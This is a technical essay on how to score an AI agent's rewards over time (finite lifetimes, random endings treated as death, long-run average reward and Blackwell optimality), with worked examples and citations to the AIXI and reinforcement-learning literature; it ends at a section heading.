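Physics might supply the lifetime. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that definitions of AI should use only finite sets. He writes that infinite sets cause the difficulties that make AIXI uncomputable, and that they aren't needed to describe our universe. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. This limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so Hibbard takes 10¹²⁴ bits as a bound that will hold for the next trillion years.

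Hibbard bounds time in the same way, by dividing a trillion years by the Planck time of about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, which gives about 3 × 10⁶² steps. (He prints 5 × 10⁶¹, which is too low for his inputs.) With finitely many actions, observations and time steps, there are finitely many histories and policies. He also allows only finitely many values for utilities and probabilities.

Hibbard's approach proves that an optimal policy exists, because a finite list of policies has a best member, and the reward for claiming can't rise forever if only finitely many rewards are possible. The approach also helps with learning. Hibbard models the environment with programs whose memory has a fixed limit, and shows that an agent can find the most probable such program for any history by a finite search, although the search takes exponentially long.

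The bound of 3 × 10⁶² steps is much weaker as a way to choose m. It is a fixed lifetime, so an agent that used it in the claim-once environment would keep waiting for as long as its reward could still rise, possibly for most of a trillion years. The bound also depends on Hibbard's choice of a trillion years as well as on physics, because the capacity of the universe keeps growing. He says that a much larger limit would serve as well, provided it is finite. That is true for proving that a best policy exists, but different limits can make different policies best.

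Finite memory doesn't make a history finite. A machine with a single state can give a reward of 1 in every cycle forever, so total reward can still be infinite unless time is also limited. A designer who is confident that the universe is finite must still give an endless stream of rewards a probability of exactly zero to rule out infinite totals. Hibbard's analysis of learning lets the length of the history go to infinity. His agents maximise a sum of discounted utilities, so he doesn't rely on finiteness to weigh near rewards against distant ones.

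### Does a finite lifetime make the agent easier to compute?

One might still prefer a fixed lifetime because a finite calculation sounds easier than an infinite one. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compared the difficulty of an undiscounted lifetime of m cycles with that of an endless discounted history. They used the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them.

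The lowest level contains computable problems, for which some program gives the right answer and stops. The next level contains limit-computable problems, for which some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, but gives no signal when it has settled. A user can stop it at any time and take the latest answer. The level above that contains the problems that such a program could solve with an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. Each further level needs a stronger oracle. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because ordinary computers cannot approximate anything higher.

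The table gives their upper bound on each agent's level, so a problem may be easier than its entry.

| Agent | Horizon | Exactly optimal policy | Nearly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Either | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | Either | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, iterative value | Fixed lifetime | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
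| AIXI, iterative value | Endless, discounted | Two levels above limit computable | One level above limit computable |

In every row, exact optimality is one level higher than near-optimality because two actions can tie. If one action is better than another, a program that computes both values ever more precisely will eventually detect the difference. If the values are equal, the program will never find a difference, but it can never rule out that more precision would reveal one. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε can stop as soon as its estimates are precise enough. Ties are a problem even for an agent with a short lifetime in a known environment, if the probabilities are numbers that a computer can only approximate. If they are exact fractions, the computer can settle every comparison.

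The type of horizon matters only under the iterative value, which is how Hutter originally defined AIXI's value for an endless history. Some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop producing percepts, as if the environment had ended. The iterative value counts a reward only if the history continues to the end of the horizon. For a fixed lifetime m, a computer can confirm this by running the program until it has produced m percepts. For an endless history, it would have to confirm that the program never stops producing percepts, which no finite run can show.

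Maximising the iterative value also leads to bad choices. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe an environment in which one action earns 1 and then ends the history, while the other earns a tiny reward once and then zeros forever. The iterative value is higher for the action with the tiny reward, because the history with the larger one doesn't last. Their recursive value counts each reward when it arrives, weighted by the probability that the history lasts until then. It is higher for the action with the larger reward, and it removes the difference between the two types of horizon.

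An endless horizon can be as easy to plan for as a finite one because discounting makes the distant future negligible. In a known computable environment, the agent can plan as if its life ended at its effective horizon, with the threshold set to ε/2. Such a plan may still be impractical to compute, because two actions and two responses per cycle allow about 10⁵⁴ histories over a horizon of 90 cycles.

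A finite lifetime does not make AIXI computable. Leike and Hutter show that, for at least one choice of the universal machine that defines the mixture, computing even nearly optimal behaviour over a fixed lifetime is at least as hard as solving the halting problem. The difficulty comes from the mixture over all programs, which remains when the agent's lifetime is shortened. They prove the same lower bound, and no higher one, for exactly optimal behaviour over a fixed lifetime, so their results leave open whether that behaviour is limit computable.

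## Histories that end at an unknown time

An agent with a fixed lifetime knows in which cycle its last reward will arrive. If the history may instead end after any cycle, and the agent knows only the probability of each end time, it maximises the expected total reward up to the end, giving every reward full weight.

### How a risk of ending becomes a discount

Suppose that after each cycle the history continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. Reaching cycle k takes k − 1 continuations, so the agent receives the reward of cycle k with probability γᵏ⁻¹. If E[rₖ] is the expected reward of cycle k given that the history gets that far, then

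expected total = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + ….

This is a geometrically discounted sum. Its weights start at 1 instead of γ, which scales every policy's value by the same factor. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025), Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte trace the equivalence to work by Cyrus Derman in 1970.

At γ = 0.95 the expected lifetime is 20 cycles and the median is 14, which equals the effective horizon. In the claim-once environment the agent claims in cycle 5, as it did under the discount, but now it has a reason to hurry because the history may end while it waits.

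Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only for expectations. A reward of 1 in every cycle has a discounted sum of exactly 20. Over a random lifetime, the undiscounted sum is the number of cycles in that lifetime, which is 1 in 5% of cases and more than 60 in about 5%.

Other probability distributions over the lifetime give other discounts. If Sₖ is the probability of reaching cycle k, then Sₖ is the weight on that cycle's reward. For a fixed lifetime of m cycles, Sₖ is 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards. The agent keeps its plans, unlike one with a moving horizon. Once it has reached cycle j, its probability of reaching a later cycle k is Sₖ/Sⱼ, and dividing all the remaining weights by Sⱼ leaves its ranking of plans unchanged.

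Here γ describes a risk that a designer can try to measure, which is an advantage over an ordinary discount. If the machine faces no such risk, or a different one, assuming γ = 0.95 amounts to preferring early rewards.

### A certain end with an infinite expected total

The sum S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … is the expected lifetime. If the expected lifetime is finite, rewards between 0 and 1 have a finite expected total. The expected lifetime can be infinite even when the history is certain to end.

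Suppose the probability of reaching cycle k is 1/k. This probability shrinks to zero as k grows, so the history is certain to end. Half of all histories end after the first cycle, and only one in a hundred reaches cycle 100. Yet a policy that earns a reward of 1 in every cycle has an expected total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. A policy that earns 0.1 in every cycle also has an infinite expected total, so the two policies tie, just as they did when the history never ended. Every history has a finite total, but the very long ones are not quite rare enough to keep the expectation finite.

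The ties appear only when policies can keep earning. In the claim-once environment, a claim in cycle t is now worth (1/t)(1 − 1/t). This value is highest in cycle 2, at 1/4, so the agent still has a clear best choice.

A lifetime of this kind arises naturally if the agent doesn't know γ and considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average of γᵏ⁻¹ over that range is 1/k. The expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which is finite for each γ below 1, but its average over all γ is infinite because of the values close to 1.

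Biologists and economists know the continuous version of this. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers the hazard rate, which is the risk per unit of time that a future reward will be lost. A known constant hazard rate justifies exponential discounting, the continuous form of geometric weights. If the rate is uncertain, the discount can have another shape. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) restates Sozou's main case, in which beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean c. The probability of surviving to time t is then 1/(1 + ct), which falls like 1/t when t is large.

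*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a survival probability of 1/(1 + t/β)^α for a wider family of beliefs about the hazard rate, the gamma distributions. The expected lifetime is β/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Sozou's case has α = 1, the largest value for which the expected lifetime is infinite. Whether the expected total is finite therefore depends on how much probability the agent assigns to hazard rates very close to zero, which is hard to settle by observation.

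### The missing probability in AIXI

So far the designer has had to supply the risk that the history ends, but AIXI's beliefs appear to include such a risk already because they are semimeasures. In an ordinary probability distribution, the probabilities of a history's possible continuations add up to the probability of the history itself, while in a semimeasure they can add up to less. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, bit sequences that begin with 0 have probability 1/4, as do those that begin with 1, which leaves 1/2 unassigned.

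The gap comes from the programs in AIXI's mixture that eventually stop producing percepts. In the correspondence Leike describes, a program receives random coin flips as input, and the probability of a string is the probability that the program's output begins with that string. If the program gets stuck in a loop, the remaining probability is not assigned to any continuation. No algorithm can pick out all such programs, so AIXI's mixture has to include them.

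In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in the current cycle. A policy chooses an action only after it receives a percept, so if no percept comes, the agent never acts again, and they consider it natural to call this death. Wyeth and Hutter show that this interpretation is mathematically sound, because every semimeasure that starts with probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over both finite and endless histories. In that distribution, the missing probability after a history is the probability that the history ends there.

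This chance of death does not make AIXI's undiscounted total finite, because the mixture still contains the environment that gives a reward of 1 forever. Martin and colleagues keep a discount in their definition of value.

### Death as a state with zero reward

One can also model death as a trap, a state that the agent never leaves and in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent if the trap's reward is 0. They take an environment with missing probability and add a new percept with reward 0. The new percept receives the missing probability in each cycle, and once it occurs, it recurs forever. The probabilities now add up to 1, and every policy has the same value as before because the new percept adds only zero rewards.

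AIXI therefore treats death as worth exactly 0, although nobody chose that number. Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action with a nonzero value:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent does not take an action that leads to certain immediate death.
- If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent takes one.

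Death is the worst possible outcome for an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best for one whose rewards lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

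An agent that must learn its environment has a further difficulty, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that differ only in that one ends the history with probability 1/2 in every cycle and the other never ends it. Each cycle the agent survives doubles the odds in favour of the safe environment. After ten cycles the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the agent's estimate of the risk in the next cycle has fallen from 1/4 to about 1/2,000, even if the true risk is still 1/2.

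Martin and colleagues prove in general that survival never raises the weight of a risky environment relative to its safe counterpart. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the history it experiences. This limit matters only if the history never ends, which has probability zero if the true risk stays at 1/2, but the agent's false confidence starts to grow with the first risk it survives. That confidence doesn't extend to risks the agent has avoided, since an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

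### The perilous environment

The two theorems deal with certain death. Wyeth and Hutter also give an example where death is only a risk, which they call the "perilous" environment. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the history ends before the agent gets anything. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

An agent that always takes action 1 has the value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If it always takes action 2, it receives the reward of cycle t only if it has survived t risks, which has probability (1/2)ᵗ. Its value is

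2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

Action 1 is better. Both actions have an expected reward of 1 in the current cycle, but action 2 also puts all later rewards at risk. If the agent instead received its reward of 2 before the history could end, always taking action 2 would be worth 4/3 and would be the better choice.

Without the discount, action 1 has a larger advantage. Its total is infinite, while the expected total of always taking action 2 is 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2.

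If we now subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Still without a discount, always taking action 1 gives a total of minus infinity. Always taking action 2 gives an expected total of −(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = −1, and no policy does better. The agent now benefits when the history ends. Each time it takes action 2, it gets 0 from then on if the history ends immediately, but if the history continues, it gets −1 at once and another −1 in expectation later.

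With discounting, such a shift doesn't change the ranking of policies if the history cannot end, so Leike allows these shifts only if the environment's probabilities add up to 1. When the history can end, subtracting 3 from each reward lowers a policy's expected total by 3 times the expected number of rewards it receives. Always taking action 1 brings infinitely many rewards, so 3 is subtracted infinitely many times. Always taking action 2 brings one reward on average, so its expected total falls by 3, from 2 to −1.

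Subtracting a constant can change the ranking even when all the rewards stay positive. With the discount restored, subtracting 0.6 leaves rewards of 0.4 and 1.4. Always taking action 1 is then worth 0.4 and always taking action 2 is worth about 0.47, so the agent accepts an even chance of death in every cycle.

Engineers can use the same effect deliberately. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles to walk. In their model, exceeding limits such as those on joint torque lowers the probability that the agent goes on collecting rewards. They prove that adding a constant to every reward adds that constant times a survival probability to the normalised value. The humanoid's reward is 1 minus a measure of effort, and the 1 rewards it for surviving. If the reward were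 just minus the effort, the humanoid would do best to break the limits early.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and in the summary *AIXI with general utility functions* Wyeth writes that interpreting the missing probability as death lacks sufficient justification. A program in the mixture may be a useful predictor without literally describing the world. If it stops producing output, its predictions end, but the world may well continue. Conversely, a machine can be destroyed in an environment that goes on producing blank percepts forever, and then no probability is missing.

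Their alternative treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then stands for a set of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing probability among the endless continuations of the history. They score a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest score.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, this changes nothing, because the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death. In the perilous environment, however, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 in every cycle. Always taking action 2 then gives a reward of 2 in cycle t with probability (1/2)ᵗ and 1 otherwise, so it is worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 and now beats action 1.

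A third option is normalisation, which rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Action 2 then gives 2 with certainty. The table shows the discounted values under each treatment, before and after subtracting 3 from every possible reward.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Action 1, after subtracting 3 | Action 2, after subtracting 3 |
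|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Worst case, rewards 1 and 2 possible | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Worst case, reward 0 also possible | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Shifting the rewards reverses the ranking only under the death reading. In the worst-case rows, the lowest possible reward shifts along with the others, so every policy loses exactly 3. A designer who prefers the death reading can prevent the reversal by adding an explicit death state and subtracting 3 from its reward too.

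The worst-case rule is odd too, because adding 0 to the list of possible rewards changes the agent's choice even though the environment never gives that reward. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and they leave open whether some form of normalisation would be better. One technical advantage of the rule is that, for suitable utility functions, a computer can approximate the worst-case value ever more closely from below, which is not generally possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter say this does not directly make a nearly optimal AIXI easier to compute.

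Under the ignorance reading, there is also no random end, so every history continues forever. Without a discount, both policies in the perilous environment then have an infinite total reward if the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and a total of minus infinity after the subtraction.

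## The long-run average reward

An agent that keeps earning forever has an infinite total, but it still earns at some rate. After m cycles, its running average is

Uₘ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m.

The average reward is the limit, if it exists, of the mean reward Uₘ over the first m cycles as m grows. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does Uₘ, so the average can't be infinite. An agent that earns 0.1 in every cycle and an agent that earns 1 tie under the plain total, because both totals are infinite, but their averages are 0.1 and 1.

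### Averages that never settle

The limit can fail to exist even though Uₘ is bounded. In Hutter's example, runs of 1s and 0s alternate, and each run is twice as long as the one before.

| Last completed run | Cycles so far | Rewards of 1 so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| two 0s | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| four 1s | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| eight 0s | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| sixteen 1s | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
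| thirty-two 0s | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| sixty-four 1s | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

After n pairs of runs, the agent has received 1 + 4 + … + 4ⁿ⁻¹ = (4ⁿ − 1)/3 rewards of 1 in 4ⁿ − 1 cycles, an average of exactly 1/3. The next run adds 4ⁿ rewards of 1 and raises the average to (4ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(6 × 4ⁿ − 3), which approaches 2/3 as n grows. The average never converges because each run is one cycle longer than the whole history before it.

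If the runs grow more slowly, with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, each run eventually becomes a negligible share of the history, and the average converges to 1/2. If each run is q times as long as the last, the average swings between 1/(q + 1) and q/(q + 1), so faster growth widens the swings. With tenfold growth, the average swings between 1/11 and 10/11.

A designer can still score the doubling runs by their lower average of 1/3 or their upper average of 2/3. The choice matters if the agent could instead have a steady 0.5 per cycle, which beats the runs on the lower average but not on the upper. The lower average is cautious because, for any margin the designer chooses, the running average eventually stops falling more than that margin below it. It therefore protects a designer who can't control when someone will stop the machine and count the reward. The upper average is optimistic, since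 it suits only someone who can pick a good moment to stop. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) uses the lower average.

When chance is involved, the order of the expectation and the limit also matters. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the doubling runs or the same sequence with 0s and 1s exchanged. The expected reward is 1/2 in every cycle, so the expected running average is also 1/2. But in both possible histories the running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected lower average is 1/3. Lee and Ryu take the expectation first, which gives 1/2. A designer who wants a guarantee for the history that happens should take the lower average first.

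### What a finite start is worth

The rewards in any finite initial stretch do not affect the long-run average. Suppose two histories differ only in their rewards in the first n cycles. Their totals after m cycles differ by at most n, so their running averages differ by at most n/m. This difference shrinks to zero as m grows, so the two histories have the same lower and upper averages. If the running average of one history has a limit, the running average of the other has the same limit.

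The first consequence is unlimited patience. Legg's exploring agent now scores 1 and his steady agent 0.5, whether the exploration lasts 90 cycles or 90 billion. No fixed discount factor below 1 favours the exploring agent for every length of exploration. But the average also favours sacrifices that take extremely long to recover. An agent that earns 0.9 per cycle would give up a million cycles of reward to earn 0.900001 per cycle afterwards, although it would need another 900 billion cycles to make up the loss.

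Patience works well in Hutter's holiday environment, where working √l days in a row allows l days of holiday. If an agent plans for a known lifetime, its best plan turns into working forever as that lifetime grows. Under the long-run average, however, an optimal plan exists. The agent can work for one day and rest for one, work for two and rest for four, work for three and rest for nine, and so on. After 10 rounds it has rested on 87.5% of its days, and after 100 rounds on 98.5%. This share tends to 1, which is the highest average possible.

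The second consequence is that wasted cycles may not lower the average. An agent that idles for a million cycles and then behaves perfectly has the same average as one that behaves perfectly from the start. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes the same point about an arbitrary policy followed for any finite number of cycles. Even infinitely many wasted cycles can leave the average unchanged if they become rare enough. If an agent earns 0 in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 1 in all others, it has wasted about √m of its first m cycles, so its average is still 1. In the claim-once environment, where only a single reward is available, every policy has an average of 0, including the one that never claims.

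This indifference is dangerous for an agent that decides one cycle at a time. If the agent can resume work later, idling now never lowers the best average it can still achieve. The agent can therefore justify idling in every cycle, which gives it an average of 0.

### A best average that no policy reaches

Suppose an agent can wait as long as it likes without reward, and if it stops waiting in cycle k, it earns 1 − 1/k in that cycle and every later one. Stopping in cycle k gives a long-run average of 1 − 1/k, so the supremum is 1. No policy attains it, because waiting forever gives 0 and a randomised policy only averages values below 1.

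At γ = 0.95, a discounting agent would stop in cycle 5 and earn 0.8 per cycle from then on. An agent that maximizes the average always does better by waiting one more cycle before it stops, so it can wait forever and earn nothing, as in the claim-once environment.

The continuity condition from Wyeth and Hutter can't be used to show that an optimal policy exists here, because the average reward doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the history. The average is therefore discontinuous unless the environment leaves the agent little influence over its long-run rewards. A proof has to rely on the structure of the environment instead.

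### When every state stays reachable

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, if a policy's actions depend only on the current state, the expected share of time spent in each state converges, so the policy's average reward exists. There are only finitely many deterministic policies of this kind, so for any starting state, one of them has the highest average. Policies that also depend on the past can do no better.

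Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, also assume that the process is communicating, meaning that from every state, some policy can reach every other state. The best average is then the same from every starting state, because an agent in a bad state can travel to a good one, and the finite journey doesn't affect the average. This insensitivity to the start becomes an advantage for a learner, which can make many mistakes and still achieve the best average.

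### Gain, relative value and the Bellman equation

The usual name for a policy's average reward is its gain, g. To find the best policy, one also needs a relative value h(s) for each state s. The difference h(s) − h(s′) measures how much more total reward the agent can expect in the long run if it starts in s instead of s′. In a communicating process, the average-reward Bellman equation links the two quantities:

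g + h(s) = the maximum over actions of (immediate reward + expected h of the next state).

If an action satisfies this equation and earns more than g now, it must lead, on average, to states with a lower relative value than the current state.

Consider a machine that is either good or worn.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run gently | 0.6 | good |
| Good | run hard | 1 | good or worn, equally likely |
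| Worn | run on | 0.4 | worn |
| Worn | repair | 0 | good |

Suppose the best policy is to run the machine hard when it is good and repair it when it is worn. Only differences in h matter, so we can set h(good) = 0. The equation for the worn state is then g + h(worn) = 0 + h(good) = 0, so h(worn) = −g. The equation for the good state is g = 1 + h(worn)/2 = 1 − g/2. The solution is g = 2/3 and h(worn) = −2/3.

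We still have to check that the other actions do no better. Running gently gives 0.6 + 0, which is 1/15 less than 2/3. Running on with a worn machine gives 0.4 − 2/3 = −4/15, while repairing gives 0, so the guess was right. For comparison, always running gently earns 0.6 per cycle, and running hard without repairs averages 0.4 in the long run.

To see why a solution of the equation proves that the policy is optimal, rearrange it. For any action in any state,

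reward ≤ g + h(current state) − expected h(next state).

Now add this up over m cycles of any policy, even one with memory. The relative values of the states in between cancel, which leaves

expected total ≤ m × g + h(first state) − expected h(state after m cycles).

Since h lies between −2/3 and 0, dividing by m shows that the long-run average is at most g. A policy that takes a maximising action in every cycle turns the inequality into an equality and so achieves g.

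The same inequality also covers lifetimes the designer doesn't know. For any m, even the best plan for exactly m cycles beats the run-hard-and-repair policy by at most 2/3 in expected total reward, which is the span of h (the difference between its highest and lowest values). The designer therefore loses less than one cycle's reward by ignoring the lifetime. This guarantee is much stronger than a high average, and it holds only for policies that take maximising actions from the start. A policy that runs the good machine gently for a million cycles before switching to the best policy has the same gain of 2/3, but it loses about 66,667 in total reward.

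### Bias and Blackwell optimality

The bias of a policy breaks such ties. It is the long-run total of each cycle's expected reward minus the gain, after averaging out any regular oscillation. For the run-hard-and-repair policy, the bias is 2/9 from a good machine and −4/9 from a worn one. Over a long lifetime of m cycles, an agent that starts with a good machine can therefore expect a total reward of about 2m/3 + 2/9. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain.

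Two policies can tie on both gain and bias. For example, the reward sequences 1, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 0, … both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. This criterion ranks the first sequence higher because its reward comes earlier. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy.

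An expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, review explains the link. As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted value equals

gain/(1 − γ) + bias + terms that vanish.

The first term grows without bound, so an agent with a high enough γ ranks policies by gain first. It ranks policies with equal gain by bias, and the vanishing terms matter only if the biases are also equal. In the machine example, the threshold is γ = 0.5. Below that, the agent keeps running a worn machine because the benefit of a repair comes too late. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the general result that the discount factors divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy.

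With infinitely many states, there may be no threshold. In the environment where the agent chooses when to stop waiting, it does best to stop in cycle 5 at γ = 0.95, at around cycle 100 at γ = 0.9999 and at around cycle 1,000 at γ = 0.999999. No policy remains optimal as γ approaches 1. (Hutter's own comparison of average and discounted value covers general environments, but it concerns when the two numbers agree, not whether a best policy exists.)

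### What an agent can compute and learn

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite process has a discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. One could therefore find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem with γ above this threshold. But the threshold may be extremely close to 1, and the work needed to solve a discounted problem grows with 1/(1 − γ). *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) improves the known bounds on how close to 1 γ must be. As of October 2026, it was not known whether an algorithm could find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

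*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) uses Blackwell thresholds to solve two-player average-payoff games without chance moves in smoothed polynomial time. This means hard cases may exist, but small random changes to the payoffs make the expected running time polynomial.

Learning raises another difficulty, because a finite amount of noisy data cannot establish that two policies have exactly equal gains. Boone and Tuynman give an example with two policies whose gains are 2 and 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is 0, the first policy is better because it has the higher bias, but if θ is even slightly positive, the second is better because it has the higher gain.

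Their algorithm treats policies as tied if they are within a small tolerance of each other, and shrinks the tolerance as data accumulate. The probability that it recommends a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal tends to zero. However, they prove that a learner can stop after finitely many cycles and certify its answer at a chosen confidence level only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman equation. The same condition applies to gain, bias and Blackwell optimality, so asking only for the best average doesn't make an answer easier to certify. The machine meets the condition because the rejected actions fall short by 1/15 and 4/15.

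The amount of data a learner needs depends partly on the span of h. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) shows how to reach the best possible rate without knowing the span in advance, provided the learner can sample any action in any state without having to travel there first.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses Blackwell optimality, in training language models to reason. The aim is to find the policy with the shortest answers among the policies with the highest success rate. A discount factor close enough to 1 makes that policy optimal, while a lower one may favour short answers that are more often wrong.

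### When mistakes are permanent

Suppose nobody can repair the machine. A worn machine now earns 0.4 forever, while a good one can earn 0.6 forever if the agent runs it gently. The best gain depends on the state, so the single Bellman equation has no solution. For a worn machine, the equation requires g = 0.4. For a good machine, the left-hand side is then 0.4 + h(good), but the option of running gently makes the right-hand side at least 0.6 + h(good).

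The general theory replaces the single equation with two, which Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, state as follows:

g(s) = the maximum over actions of the expected g of the next state,

g(s) + h(s) = the maximum, over only those actions that achieve the first maximum, of (immediate reward + expected h of the next state).

Under the first equation, the agent must choose actions that lead to the highest expected gain, whatever their immediate rewards. Running a good machine hard leads to an expected gain of (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5, compared with 0.6 for running it gently. The first equation therefore rules out running hard, and would even if running hard once gave a reward of 1,000.

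Permanent mistakes also make the gain jump as the policy changes. An agent that runs the good machine hard with probability one in a million per cycle will eventually wear it out, so its gain is 0.4. If it lowers that probability to zero, its gain is 0.6. This is a problem for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy through small changes to its action probabilities. Lee and Ryu prove the first formula for such improvements that allows permanent mistakes, but only for policies that give every action a positive probability. Their guarantee compares a policy with the best policy of this kind. Without repairs, every such policy has a gain of 0.4, so a policy can meet the guarantee and still fall well short of the achievable 0.6.

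Yu and Heidt's algorithm first divides the states into regions within which the agent can move freely, and learns the best average available in each. It then decides whether the agent should stay in its region or leave for another. For the machine without repairs, the choice is between staying with a good machine, worth 0.6, and taking a risk worth 0.5. Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only policies with the best gain from every state. To their knowledge, their algorithms are the first to do this for all finite processes without discounting and essentially without a model.

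The word "essentially" is needed because the algorithm must be told which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. It may also need data from several separate runs, since one run can end in a region from which the agent never reaches the others. A policy with the best gain can still lose reward unnecessarily along the way. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, the agent can leave a region by a direct route with reward −K or a longer one with reward 2. Both routes lead to the same gain, and the basic algorithm may choose the direct one however large K is. Yu and Heidt add two algorithms that reduce such losses, one of which aims for nearly the best bias.

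AIXI has none of these aids. It gets only one history and isn't told which transitions are possible. Leike notes that its environments may also have infinitely many states and contain traps. Relative values may not exist in such environments either. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* accepts that these values could be infinite, since they could still be ranked, but points out that they might oscillate forever, which would bring back the convergence problem that the average was meant to avoid.

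### The case for and against the average

For a task that continues indefinitely, such as running a factory or routing network traffic, the average is a natural goal. A manager would normally judge a factory by its output per day, without giving extra weight to the first week. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers usually measure trained agents by their undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps, which is closer to the average than to a discounted sum. They also show that a discount factor set too low can produce the wrong policy, while one set too high slows learning. Ties between policies with the same average can also be harmless. In a finite process where every policy based on the current state alone keeps returning to every state, any such policy with the best gain takes a maximising action in every state. Its expected total over any lifetime therefore falls short of the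 best possible by at most the span of h.

One argument against using the average reward is computational. With a discount, each round of the standard method for solving the Bellman equation shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. The undiscounted version has no such guarantee and may never converge. Some experiments had nevertheless suggested that learning with averages was faster, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, argue that the scaling of the inputs may have caused the difference. They show that the values learned with a discount converge to the relative values as γ approaches 1.

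The average also works badly for tasks that end. If rewards stop when a task is complete, every policy has an average of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher propose restarting the task each time, with one cycle for the restart, but this changes the goal from reward per attempt to reward per cycle. A policy that takes 10 cycles to earn 1 then averages 1/11, or about 0.09, and ranks below one that takes 5 cycles to earn 0.6 and averages 0.1. This ranking is right for a factory that starts another product at once, but wrong for a surgeon whose next patient won't arrive until tomorrow.

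The most serious objection is that every real agent stops after finitely many cycles, and the average places no limit on what the agent loses before then. For the repairable machine, the Bellman equation limited this loss to 2/3, which is negligible over any long lifetime. The average is easy to defend wherever a similar limit is small compared with the time the agent will run. In a general environment there may be no such limit, and an agent with a perfect average could spend its whole working life preparing to earn reward.

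## When the average and the discounted value agree

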